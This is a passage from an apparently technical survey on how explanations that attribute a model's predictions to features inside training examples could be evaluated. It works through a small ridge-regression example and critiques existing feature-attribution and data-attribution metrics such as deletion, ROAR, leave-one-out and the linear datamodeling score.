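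Another approach fills in a value that is likely given the example's other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this gives the same result as filling in values regardless of the other features only if the features are independent. In the ridge data, only the point (0, 2) has a first feature of zero, so the likely value of its second feature is 2, and "removing" that feature changes nothing.

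*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right way to fill in a feature depends on the application. Ignoring the other features when filling it in gives attributions that are true to the model, while taking them into account gives attributions that are true to the data. The argument concerns test inputs, but it applies at least as strongly to training inputs, since the model learns from whatever value replaces the feature.

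### Redundant and interacting features

Suppose the training set contains a second copy of (0, 2). The weight w₂ rises from 4/5 to 8/9, and the prediction becomes 2.67. Each copy's second feature has a share of 1.33. But setting one of them to zero and retraining lowers the prediction by only 0.27, because the other copy alone keeps w₂ at 4/5. The two effects add up to only a fifth of the prediction. Someone who tested one edit at a time would conclude that neither feature matters much, even though the two together account for the whole prediction.

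Interactions between features cause the opposite problem. If a training photograph affects a prediction only when it shows both an animal's ears and its snout, erasing either part removes the entire effect. Editing one part at a time therefore credits each part with the whole effect, and the credits add up to twice the actual effect.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, handles both cases by averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Each copy in the ridge example gets (2.4 + 0.27)/2 = 1.33, and the ears and snout each get half of the effect. This is one convention among others for dividing credit. Influence functions and removing examples one at a time both give duplicate examples identical scores, which Zhang and colleagues count as a limitation. Methods that follow the course of training can give duplicates different scores, since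 the model may have more left to learn when it sees one copy than when it sees the other. Whether duplicates should get different scores depends on the target.

A method can also score a set of examples as a whole instead of dividing credit within it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set by how much removing it increases uncertainty about the test output. This favors diverse sets, because a second copy of an example adds little to a set that already contains the first.

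### One trained model or many?

Redundancy also makes the correct explanation depend on which model it explains. Suppose every sheep in Bacha and George's training set had come with a blue square as well as a red one. Two training runs might then produce equally accurate networks, one relying on the red square and the other on the blue.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete (ranking every pair of features) all at once. A complete and stable ranking must put the same square first for every network, which is wrong for some of them. The theorem concerns ordinary feature attribution, but the argument requires only that equally good models rely on different features. Averaging over an ensemble of models avoids the problem, but the ranking then describes the ensemble instead of a single model.

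Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make this change explicit for whole training examples. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order, so the same dataset can produce many different models. They therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution. The influence of an example z is the difference between two distributions of the output:

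distributional influence = Δ(outputs when training on all data, outputs when training without z)

The user chooses the difference function Δ. It can be the change in the output's average or variance, or the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If removing an example raises the output by 1 in half the training runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average doesn't change but the distribution does.

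This choice can change which example is ranked most influential. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that example 30 had the largest effect on the average prediction, while example 31 had the largest effect as measured by Wasserstein distance. Removing example 31 shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. For an image generator trained on artworks, the two measures and a single-run analysis each gave different examples as the most influential.

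One could instead fix every random choice and explain that single run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that training can be chaotic, so even with those choices fixed, a small change to the data may lead to a very different model. Removing an example also changes when later examples appear in training. Editing one feature avoids this because the number and order of examples stay the same, but the edited run can still diverge from the original.

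The definition extends easily to features, by comparing training on the original data with training on data in which one feature has changed. In the ridge model, the answer is the same for a single trained model as for the distribution of models over training runs, since training always ends at the same weights. In a deep network, the two can differ. A developer who wants to know why the network already in use mistook a sheep for a cow needs an explanation of that network, while one who is cleaning the data for the next training run should care more about the distribution, because the next network will be a new draw from it.

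### What axioms leave open

Some researchers start from axioms, which are properties that any good explanation should have, and work out which scores satisfy them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, do this for whole training examples. One of their axioms requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other. Another requires that a lack of influence between two examples be mutual, provided that each affects its own prediction. They prove that a score satisfies these and three further axioms exactly when it has the form

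score of training example i for test input x = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The weight αᵢ is the same for every test input, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Many existing methods, including influence functions, have this form. A separate efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the prediction.

The theorem rules out a lot, but it doesn't determine K or the weights. For example, suppose we lower the label of (1, 0) in the ridge example from 1 to 0.8, so that w₁ becomes 0.8 and the prediction for the test point (3, 0) becomes 2.4. We can use the labels as weights, with K(xᵢ, x) = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ, as in the original calculation. We can also use the ordinary inner product as the kernel and weight each training point by its error divided by λ, (label − prediction)/λ. The model fits (1, 0) exactly, so the second option gives that point zero weight.

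*2D-Shapley* goes further by assigning a value to every cell, meaning each pairing of a training example with a feature. Its axioms are two-dimensional versions of the Shapley axioms. For instance, reordering the rows or columns of the table must not change any cell's value. Liu and colleagues prove that exactly one set of values satisfies the axioms for a given measure of the model's usefulness. They use overall performance, but the theorem also allows a single prediction as the measure. Trained on (1, 0) alone, the ridge model would predict 1.2, and trained on (2, 0) alone or on both points, it would predict 2.4. Averaging each point's effect on the prediction over the two orders in which the points can be added gives (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 for (1, 0) and (2.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.8 for (2, 0).

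| Rule | Credit to the first feature of (1, 0) | Credit to the first feature of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized representer, labels as weights | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Generalized representer, errors as weights | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2D-Shapley, applied to the prediction | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The scores in every row add up to 2.4, and each row comes from a rule that satisfies its own axioms. The rules behind the first two rows even satisfy the same axioms. A metric that only checked whether the scores add up to the prediction could not distinguish between the rows.

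The 2D-Shapley value also relies on a particular idea of removal. For a cell in row i and column j, it averages the following quantity over sets of other rows S and other columns F:

h(S ∪ i, F ∪ j) − h(S ∪ i, F) − h(S, F ∪ j) + h(S, F)

Here h is the performance of a model trained on the given rows and columns. Each model uses a complete rectangular table, so it needs no replacement values, but none is trained on a dataset in which only that one cell is missing. Liu and colleagues test the scores by replacing individual cells with column averages. The test therefore measures something different from what the scores measure, even though the scores do well on it.

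An explanation can also satisfy appealing axioms without giving users what they want from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies ordinary feature attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). It proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks like identifying spurious features. Once the task is defined precisely, repeatedly running the model on suitable inputs can work better. Nobody has shown the same for training-feature attribution, but it would be unwise to assume that appealing axioms work better there.

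### Disagreement does not rule out measurement

An explanation of the ridge model can be checked once it names its target, its label rule and its replacement value, because there is then exactly one right answer. Similarly, the mean and the median of a set of incomes differ, but anyone can check a claim about either one as long as the claim names it. For ordinary feature attribution, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions.

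Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, makes the same case for models that help generate their own training data, as some language models do in the later stages of training. Papers in this area often seem to disagree about accuracy when they are studying different hypothetical changes. In one of Rege's examples, the influence of a training example has opposite signs depending on whether the later data stay the same or the altered model collects new data, and each sign is correct for the hypothetical change it describes.

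This reply works, but it makes a single metric for all purposes unlikely. A method's accuracy on shares is little evidence of its accuracy on retraining effects, and comparing two methods is fair only if both are meant to estimate the same target. The named target may also be the wrong one for the user. A company that pays several suppliers for columns of data needs shares that add up to the total. A developer who plans to crop the red squares out of the sheep photographs needs the retraining effect of that crop, and she couldn't judge from a perfect score on any other target whether the crop will work.

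## Why can metrics for ordinary feature attribution not simply be reused?

Researchers who evaluate ordinary heatmaps can take their metrics from a software library. One of the most comprehensive is Quantus, which Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) built and described in a paper of the same name. It has more than 30 metrics in six categories: faithfulness, localization, robustness, randomization, complexity and axioms. (The ridge example has already shown that conflicting explanations can satisfy the same axioms.)

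A Quantus metric takes four main arguments: a trained model, a batch of inputs, their labels, and a heatmap for each input. It therefore treats each heatmap as an explanation of one output of the model on one input. Many Quantus metrics also rerun the model on a changed version of that input. Newer toolkits, such as *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), work the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* presents a formal framework that covers only metrics that query a fixed model on changed inputs, and notes that tests involving retraining need additional structure.

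Training-feature attribution also needs the test input, which is easy to add as a fifth argument. The harder problem is that the training example affected the prediction through training, which is already finished. If we change a training photograph and run the trained model on it, we learn what the model predicts for that photograph, not how the photograph affected the test prediction.

### Deletion and insertion

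The most common faithfulness metrics mask pixels. *Deletion* removes the pixels of an image in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and averages the model's output f over the n steps. *Insertion* starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order:

deletion = (1/n) Σₖ f(x without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/n) Σₖ f(blank image plus the top k pixels of x)

A good heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two into a single score by subtracting deletion from insertion.

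A related metric, *infidelity*, also checks the size of the scores. It applies random changes I to the input and compares the change in output that the scores φ imply with the actual change:

infidelity = average of (φᵀI − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

For example, suppose two pixels each have the value 1, and their scores are 3 and 1. The scores imply that setting both pixels to zero will lower the output by 4. If the output falls by 5, the squared error is 1.

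These metrics are valid only if masking removes information and does nothing else. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Masked scans are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the black patches themselves partly cause the change in output.

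The replacement value also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but this was because it starts from an image that consists only of replacement values, and 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still far out of distribution. None of the replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. They propose using an image optimized separately for each model, which improves the trade-off between these two goals.

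Picard and colleagues prove that the problem exists even for linear models. If zeros replace the features, the best deletion scores go to methods such as gradient times input. If random noise is added to the features instead, plain gradients win. The training point (0, 2) from the ridge example shows how this can happen. Its influence on the test loss is 0.288, and the table shows the influence after a change to one feature, with the trained model held fixed:

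| Change | Influence after changing the first feature | Influence after changing the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Increase the feature by 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.242 |

Setting features to zero makes only the second feature seem to matter, while increasing them by a small amount makes the first look slightly more important. The replacement value therefore determines whether the metric favors shares or sensitivities, and researchers who accept the software's default make this choice without noticing.

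### Masking a training image

Masking a test image requires one forward pass, which is a single run of the model. For 100 predictions and ten levels of masking, deletion takes 1,000 forward passes. Testing heatmaps on the ten most influential training images for each prediction would instead take 10,000 training runs, because the model has to be retrained for each masked image. Repeating each run five times to average out the randomness of training brings the total to 50,000. Masking all ten images together would reduce this to 5,000, but then a good heatmap could hide a bad one in the combined score.

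Retraining has the advantage of leaving the test image intact, so the model never has to make a prediction for a strange, half-blank picture. But the training data now contains such pictures, and the model can learn from them.

In the sheep photographs with red squares, a correct heatmap highlights the squares, so a tester might replace each one with a square of the average color and retrain. Every sheep photograph now has a gray square, and no cow photograph does. The network can use the gray squares exactly as it used the red ones, and it will still label sheep without a square as cows. The tester would wrongly conclude that the red squares didn't matter. Masking the square in only one photograph would avoid the new shortcut but have little effect, because all the other sheep photographs would still have red squares.

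Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple linear correction to a model's outputs often reduces the bias from masking as much as more demanding remedies do. The correction can't help here because it only adjusts how a fixed model responds to masked inputs and can't undo what a model has learned from them.

### Remove and retrain

One established metric for ordinary heatmaps does include retraining. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which computes a heatmap for every image in the dataset, masks the highest-scoring pixels in each, and trains a new model on the masked images. A larger fall in accuracy indicates better heatmaps. The paper argues that the value that replaces a masked pixel is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Without retraining, accuracy could fall because information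 was lost or because the masks are unfamiliar to the model.

ROAR masks pixels in training images and retrains the model, but it cannot simply be reused for training-feature attribution. It masks each image according to which pixels mattered for the prediction on that same image, and it measures accuracy on the whole test set. Training-feature attribution gives the same training image a different heatmap for each test input, so every test input would need its own masked dataset and retraining.

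ROAR also has problems. The retrained model is not the model that the heatmaps explain, as the original paper acknowledges. Accuracy may also stay high after an important feature is removed if another feature carries the same information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another problem, *class information leakage*, in which the retrained model predicts the label from the shape of the mask, as with the gray squares. A variant, ROAD (remove and debias), fills masked pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbors, which makes the mask harder to detect. Even so, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, because the geometry of the masks can affect how much accuracy falls.

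Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets. When they removed 90% of the features, ROAR ranked all three methods below random masking. The paper attributes this largely to negative scores. Some features get negative scores because they are stronger evidence for another class than for the correct one, but they are still informative. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so these features remain and the retrained model learns from them.

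Their main remedy is to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest. With this metric, integrated gradients did best on all three datasets, as Cai and colleagues had expected from its theory. This only modestly supports the new metric, because the theory could be wrong about which method is best. In a later test on a transformer (a different type of network), integrated gradients did about as badly as random masking.

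People often use training-feature attribution to find training images that harmed a prediction, so negative scores matter at least as much as they do in ordinary feature attribution. The metric would have to specify whether to mask the most positive pixels, the most negative ones, or those with the largest scores of either sign, because each choice tests a different claim.

Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation about a hundredfold by training only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. This could make tests on training images practical, but it would miss the image's effect on the earlier layers. Bacha and George replace retraining with a single extra training step, which takes even less computation.

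### Localization

A localization metric checks whether the heatmap falls on the right part of the image, such as a box that someone has drawn around the object. One simple version is the fraction of the total score inside the marked region R:

localization = Σ_{i in R} |aᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the score of pixel i. This needs no masking or retraining, so it would be easy to apply to training images. It assumes, however, that the model uses the object. A heatmap with 90% of its weight on the red square and 10% on the sheep would score 0.1, while an outline of the sheep might score 0.9. The metric would reward the wrong explanation in exactly the kind of case that training-feature attribution is supposed to reveal.

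This problem also affects ordinary heatmaps when a model relies on the background, but having two inputs makes it worse. In Bacha and George's photograph of a person and a dog, the right region depends on whether the test image shows a person or a dog. Other pairs may have no obvious region. If a photograph of a fox counted against the label "wolf", no existing annotation marks which part of the fox was responsible. Localization makes more sense when the experimenter has planted a feature in a known place, although someone still has to confirm that the model used it.

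### Robustness to small changes

Robustness metrics are based on the idea that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, give two common versions. Here φ(x) is the explanation of input x, and ε is a small change:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

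average sensitivity = average over random ε of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

Lower is better, so a heatmap that never changes gets a perfect score whatever the model does.

A small change to the input can also greatly change the model's output. In one example in *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the network misclassified about half of the images with slight random noise and 85% with slightly more. If the prediction has changed, the explanation probably should too, so the metric may be measuring how fragile the network is. *Rethinking Robustness* therefore compares explanations only between inputs for which the model gives similar outputs.

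For training-feature attribution, we would first have to choose which input to change. If we change the test image, a different training image may become the most influential, and we would then have no matching pair of heatmaps to compare. If we change the training image but keep the trained model fixed, we measure only how stable the influence score's heatmap is.

We could also change the training image and retrain. But deep networks usually differ between training runs even on the same data, so the heatmap will usually change anyway. The metric would need to compare how much heatmaps differ between runs on identical data with how much they differ after the small change. A single training run on each version can't separate the effect of the change from the variation between runs.

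Smoothing makes robustness scores particularly hard to interpret. For ResNet-18, the network Bacha and George use for their main examples, Decker and colleagues report that SmoothGrad lowers the average sensitivity of ordinary gradient heatmaps from 0.964 to 0.779. SmoothGrad would be expected to be less affected by added noise because it averages over noisy copies of the input, so the improvement doesn't show that the smoother heatmap is more faithful.

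### Randomization

A randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. It replaces the model's parameters with random numbers and compares the heatmaps before and after:

randomization score = similarity(heatmap of the trained model, heatmap of the randomized model)

The similarity could be, for instance, the correlation between the two heatmaps' pixel rankings. High similarity is a bad sign, because the random model has learned nothing. Another version trains a new model on shuffled labels instead. These tests are good at finding useless methods, but passing them is weak evidence of quality, since a wrong heatmap can also depend on the model.

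For training-feature attribution, there are at least three things to randomize:

- **The model's parameters.** The influence score and the feature attribution will both usually change. If the heatmap changes too, we can't tell which of them caused it. The most influential training images may also be different, so the tester has to decide whether to keep the original ones.
- **The training labels.** One can shuffle all the labels and retrain, or change the label of one training example in the formula without retraining. The Euclidean similarity score of Pezeshkpour and colleagues ignores labels, so it fails the second test by design. It could still pass the first, because a model trained on shuffled labels will develop different internal representations.
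- **The test input.** We can keep the training image and pair it with a random test image. This would expose a method that simply puts an ordinary heatmap on the training image, because that heatmap doesn't depend on the test image.

The last test has no equivalent for ordinary heatmaps. It would be useful, and it needs neither retraining nor ground truth, but its results are hard to grade. If we replace a test image of a person with one of a dog, the heatmap on the photograph of a person and a dog should change. If we replace it with an image of another person, the heatmap should perhaps stay nearly the same. Without a known correct answer, it is unclear how much the heatmap should change.

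### Sparsity

Sparsity metrics, which Quantus calls complexity metrics, reward explanations that use few features. One of them is the entropy of the scores. It converts each score into a fraction of the total, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ|aⱼ|, and computes

complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If one pixel has all the credit, the result is 0. If 1,000 pixels share it equally, the result is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

This formula needs no model, so it works on any table of scores, including one for a whole training set. But its result doesn't depend on where the scores are. An explanation that highlights 1,000 pixels in one photograph gets the same 6.9 as one that highlights one pixel in each of 1,000 photographs, although a person could examine the first and could make little use of the second.

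Sparsity can also conflict with correctness. When the ridge model's training set contains two copies of (0, 2), each copy has a share of 1.33, and the complexity is ln 2, or 0.69. An explanation that arbitrarily gives all the credit to one copy has a complexity of 0, the best possible score.

Even for ordinary heatmaps, sparse explanations are not necessarily faithful. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics for images, but its average rank for faithfulness was only 12.5. Expected Gradients, which they recommend trying first, ranked last on all three complexity metrics. They point out that these metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch of highlighted pixels can count as more complex than a few scattered dots.

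### When the metrics disagree

Those results come from LATEC, the largest of these comparisons. Klein and colleagues combined 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, several model architectures, and datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds. They evaluated each of the 7,560 resulting combinations on 50 inputs, which gave 378,000 scores.

The metrics often contradicted each other, even within a category. On images, guided backpropagation (a variant of gradient heatmaps) ranked first on two of the eleven faithfulness metrics and last on another. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics in each category agreed significantly more than random rankings would. On average, faithfulness metrics passed this test in 44% of cases and robustness metrics in 40%. The complexity metrics always passed, but they may agree because they share a flaw.

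Still, rankings usually carried over from one dataset or architecture to another, so the metrics do seem to measure something consistent, though they don't all measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey advise against treating any one metric as authoritative and recommend reporting several, including where they disagree.

Disagreement also comes from differences in settings. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes that studies use different replacement values, datasets and masking thresholds, which makes it impossible to reliably compare methods from different papers. To avoid this, the paper runs all its tests in Quantus with fixed settings. Metrics for training-feature attribution would need all of these settings and others, such as the influence score, the label rule and the retraining procedure.

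### The case for reusing them anyway

These obstacles don't make the existing metrics useless. Metrics have been adapted to new kinds of explanation before. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) considers, one by one, whether established properties and metrics apply to *uncertainty attributions*, which score features by how much they contribute to a model's uncertainty.

A short wrapper program can also make training-feature attribution fit the existing software. Bacha and George compute their heatmaps by treating the influence score as if it were a model output. An evaluator can do the same with a wrapper that takes a training image and returns its influence on one fixed test prediction. Quantus could process this wrapper like an ordinary model with one input and one output, and run deletion, insertion, infidelity and robustness without retraining.

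This would take fairly little compute. With gradient cosine similarity, the wrapper computes one new gradient for each masked training image and compares it with the stored gradient of the test image. With influence functions, the product H⁻¹g_test is slow to compute but doesn't depend on the training image, so the wrapper can compute it once and reuse it.

Such tests would catch coarse errors. If a programming mistake flipped every heatmap upside down, masking the highlighted pixels would affect the influence score no more than masking random ones. Comparing deletion scores with and without smoothing could also help determine whether SmoothGrad makes Bacha and George's heatmaps more accurate or only more attractive. A lower score with smoothing would suggest better accuracy. There seems to be little reason to trust a heatmap that fails to describe its own influence score.

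The wrapper is less useful for comparing complete methods. DualXDA's heatmaps explain a different influence score from Bacha and George's, so each method would be graded against a different function. A method could do well because its influence score is easy to explain.

A heatmap can get perfect scores for faithfulness and robustness even when the influence score it explains is worthless. Suppose someone defines the influence of a training image x as xᵀx_test, which multiplies the matching pixels of the two images and adds up the results. This score ignores the model, so a heatmap that explains it contains no information about what the model learned. If the heatmap is the test image itself (φ = x_test), any change I to the training image changes the score by exactly φᵀI, so the infidelity, which measures faithfulness, is zero. The heatmap doesn't depend on the training image, so its sensitivity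 to small changes in that image, which measures robustness, is also zero.

A randomization test would catch this trick, because the heatmap stays the same when the model's parameters change. It would miss some scores that depend on the model but describe training badly, as gradient cosine similarity does in the ridge example. If we lower the second feature of (0, 2) to 1, that method's all-zero heatmap has an infidelity of zero, but retraining on the edited point raises the prediction from 2.4 to 3.

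## Why do metrics for training data attribution stop at whole examples?

Metrics for training data attribution test whether influence scores describe training correctly, which the wrapper in the previous section assumed. But these metrics use only one score per training example and don't evaluate anything inside the example.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

The most direct test is *leave-one-out* retraining. The tester removes one training example, retrains the model, and records how much the test prediction changes. The tester repeats this for every example, then computes the correlation between the changes and the influence scores.

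The ridge model predicts 2.5 for the test point (3, 0), and the training points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) have shares of 0.5, 2.0 and 0 in this prediction. Removing these points one at a time lowers the prediction by 0.1, 1.0 and 0. The correlation between the shares and these changes is 0.99, although the share of (1, 0) is five times the effect of removing it.

The leave-one-out test requires a lot of training. In *dattri*, which presents a software library for training data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 models for each of two classifiers on a set of 5,000 handwritten digits. The results can also be noisy, because one example out of thousands usually has a small effect, which random variation between training runs can hide. With a linear classifier, every method they tested had a positive correlation with the leave-one-out results. With a small neural network,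 none did well. They note that leave-one-out results are less informative for such networks, so the poor results may be due to the metric as much as the methods.

The *linear datamodeling score* removes many examples at once, which produces larger effects. The tester draws m random subsets of the training data, often half the data each, and trains a model on each one. The influence scores of the examples in a subset add up to a predicted output. The score for one test input is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs:

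score = ρ(Σ_{i in Sⱼ} τᵢ, f(Sⱼ)), over the subsets S₁, …, S_m

Here τᵢ is the influence score of training example i, f(Sⱼ) is the output of the model trained on subset Sⱼ, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The final score is the average over test inputs. For the test point (3, 0), the three possible pairs of training points give:

| Training subset | Sum of the shares | Prediction after retraining |
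|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two columns have the same order, so the shares get a perfect score of 1 even though the last sum is one point too low.

Deng and colleagues used 50 retrained models for this score. Their larger networks classified images or generated music or text. On these networks, only TRAK, a variant of influence functions, clearly beat chance, and only when it averaged over several trained models.

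### Tests with a known right answer

Other tests need only one or two trained models, because the tester decides in advance which training examples a good method should find.

Hanawa and colleagues proposed two such tests in 2021. The *identical class test* checks whether the training example with the highest influence score belongs to the class the model predicted. With ten classes of equal size, random scores pass 10% of the time. The test is a minimal requirement and is easy to game, since a method that picks any training image with the predicted label always passes.

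The *identical subclass test* is harder to game. The tester merges classes at random, for example cats with trucks, and trains a model on the merged labels. For a test image of a cat, the top-ranked training image should be a cat, even though trucks have the same label. The test assumes that the network recognizes cats and trucks in different ways.

To test the *detection of mislabeled examples*, the tester changes some training labels at random, trains a model, and then inspects the training data in an order set by the influence scores. A good order puts the wrong labels early. Yolcu and colleagues, in *DualView*, scale the result so that 1 is the best possible order, 0 is the worst, and 0.5 is chance.

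There are several ways to produce this order. Yolcu and colleagues add up the absolute influence scores of each training example over all test images. Deng and colleagues use self-influence, which is an example's influence on itself. They point out that gradient cosine similarity can't do better than chance on their version, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Bacha and George use gradient cosine similarity for their heatmaps, but we can infer little about their method from this failure, because the method never compares a training image with itself.

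In the *domain mismatch test*, the tester adds the same mark to some training images of one class, so that the model learns to associate the mark with that class. The tester then adds the mark to test images from the other classes and keeps those that the model now assigns to the marked class. A method passes if the training image it ranks highest has the mark.

*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library that includes the linear datamodeling score and versions of all four of these tests. It also has a randomization test and *top-k cardinality*, a metric that checks whether different test inputs get different lists of influential examples. Bareeva and her coauthor Anna Hedström had also worked on Quantus, and Yolcu led the work on DualXDA, so unfamiliarity with either field probably doesn't explain the lack of a metric for training-feature attribution.

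### Shuffling the pixels

Bareeva and colleagues define an explanation of one test input as a list of n numbers, one for each of the n training examples, so it cannot include heatmaps. If someone moved the scores in every training image's heatmap to random pixels, the heatmaps would become meaningless, but the influence scores would stay the same, and so would the result of every test above.

The ridge model shows this with two features instead of thousands of pixels. For the test point (3, 0), swap the credit between the two features of each training point:

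| Training point | Correct credit to first and second feature | Swapped credit | Influence score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 and 0 | 0 and 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The swapped explanation gives all the credit to a feature that is zero in the test point and in both training points that matter. It still has a leave-one-out correlation of 0.99 and a linear datamodeling score of 1. Training on more subsets would not reveal the mistake, because the metric does not use the feature credits.

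The domain mismatch test also scores only whole examples, although the tester knows exactly where the mark is. If the sheep photographs with red squares were the training data, a method would pass by ranking a photograph with a square first, whether its heatmap highlighted the square, the sheep or the sky.

Metrics stop at whole examples partly because most attribution methods do. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the vast majority of the literature attributes model behavior to individual training samples, although they list a few methods that attribute it to tokens or concepts. Whole examples are also easier to test, because deleting one requires no replacement value or label rule. Datasets come with a class label for every image, which makes the class tests easy to run, but the datasets don't label which pixels influenced which predictions.

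Computation is another obstacle. The 5,000 digits that Deng and colleagues used have 784 pixels each, so changing one pixel at a time would take 3.92 million training runs, compared with 5,000 for one run per digit. A linear datamodeling score for features could require fewer runs by changing many features in each one.

### The whole-example tests disagree

If the existing tests agreed on which influence scores were good, researchers could at least start from a reliable score and concentrate on the heatmap. The results that Yolcu and colleagues published in 2024 show that they can't. These are the scores for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits:

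| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass | Mislabeled examples | Domain mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| Influence functions | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| Representer points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| Random scores | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

The representer points method, like DualView, retrains the last layer and splits its output among the training examples. Gradient similarity here divides the inner product of the gradients by the length of the training gradient only, so it is close but not identical to gradient cosine similarity.

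Influence functions are almost perfect at finding mislabeled examples but no better than chance on the class tests. In the domain mismatch test, the training image they ranked highest never had the mark. Gradient similarity does poorly at finding mislabeled examples and well on the other tests. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that either method was excellent or useless, depending on which one they ran.

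Yolcu and colleagues point out that influence functions tend to favor examples with a large loss, which helps them find mislabeled ones. This tendency may also explain the zero for domain mismatch. The mark makes an image easy to classify, so marked images probably have a small loss and therefore little influence.

Gradient similarity scores 0.030, far below chance. Inspecting the same list from the bottom up would score 0.970, so the method does separate mislabeled examples from the rest. Its score is low because it ranks them last, and the test gives high scores only when they come first.

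Some of these numbers depend on the setup. To save time, Yolcu and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, which still took about 13 minutes per test image. On the identical class test, influence functions scored 0.107 on MNIST but 0.835 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The researchers suspect the MNIST score was low because the last layer of that network had too few parameters. But the zero for domain mismatch also appeared on CIFAR-10, where only 72 test images were usable because the network mostly ignored the mark.

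*IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found similar disagreement for text classifiers. It took four criteria from feature attribution and redefined them for whole training texts. For example, *sufficiency* in feature attribution means that the selected features are enough for the model to make the same prediction. For training texts, it means that a model trained only on the selected texts makes the same prediction as one trained on all of them. On a dataset of movie reviews, models trained on the top 100 texts from any of three methods made the same prediction at least 98% of the time, compared with 28% for models trained on 100 random texts.

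The other criteria separated the methods more. Representer points had the worst score for *completeness*, which checks whether the remaining training data can still support the prediction, on the same reviews but the best on a dataset of sentence pairs. It also looked by far the most stable on the reviews, where similar test inputs shared 66% of their top 1,000 texts, compared with about 10% for the other two methods. Gu and colleagues call such overlap abnormally high. A method that returned the same list for every input would get a perfect stability score and nearly the worst score on top-k cardinality.

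### Benchmarks for language models

Later benchmarks for language models have not resolved the disagreement. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic training examples, and tracing a stated fact to the documents that support it. No method was best on all three, and simpler tools sometimes did as well or better. In one data selection comparison, a classifier that rated documents for educational value led to an average accuracy of 50.6%, while gradient similarity led to 50.3% with about ten times the computation. Random selection led to 49.8%.

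The ranking of methods can even reverse within one task, depending on the metric. Jiao and colleagues found that LESS, a gradient-based method, was best at putting one correct document near the top of the list in fact tracing with the largest of three models. But its top 50 included only 49% of the correct documents, compared with 63% for gradient similarity.

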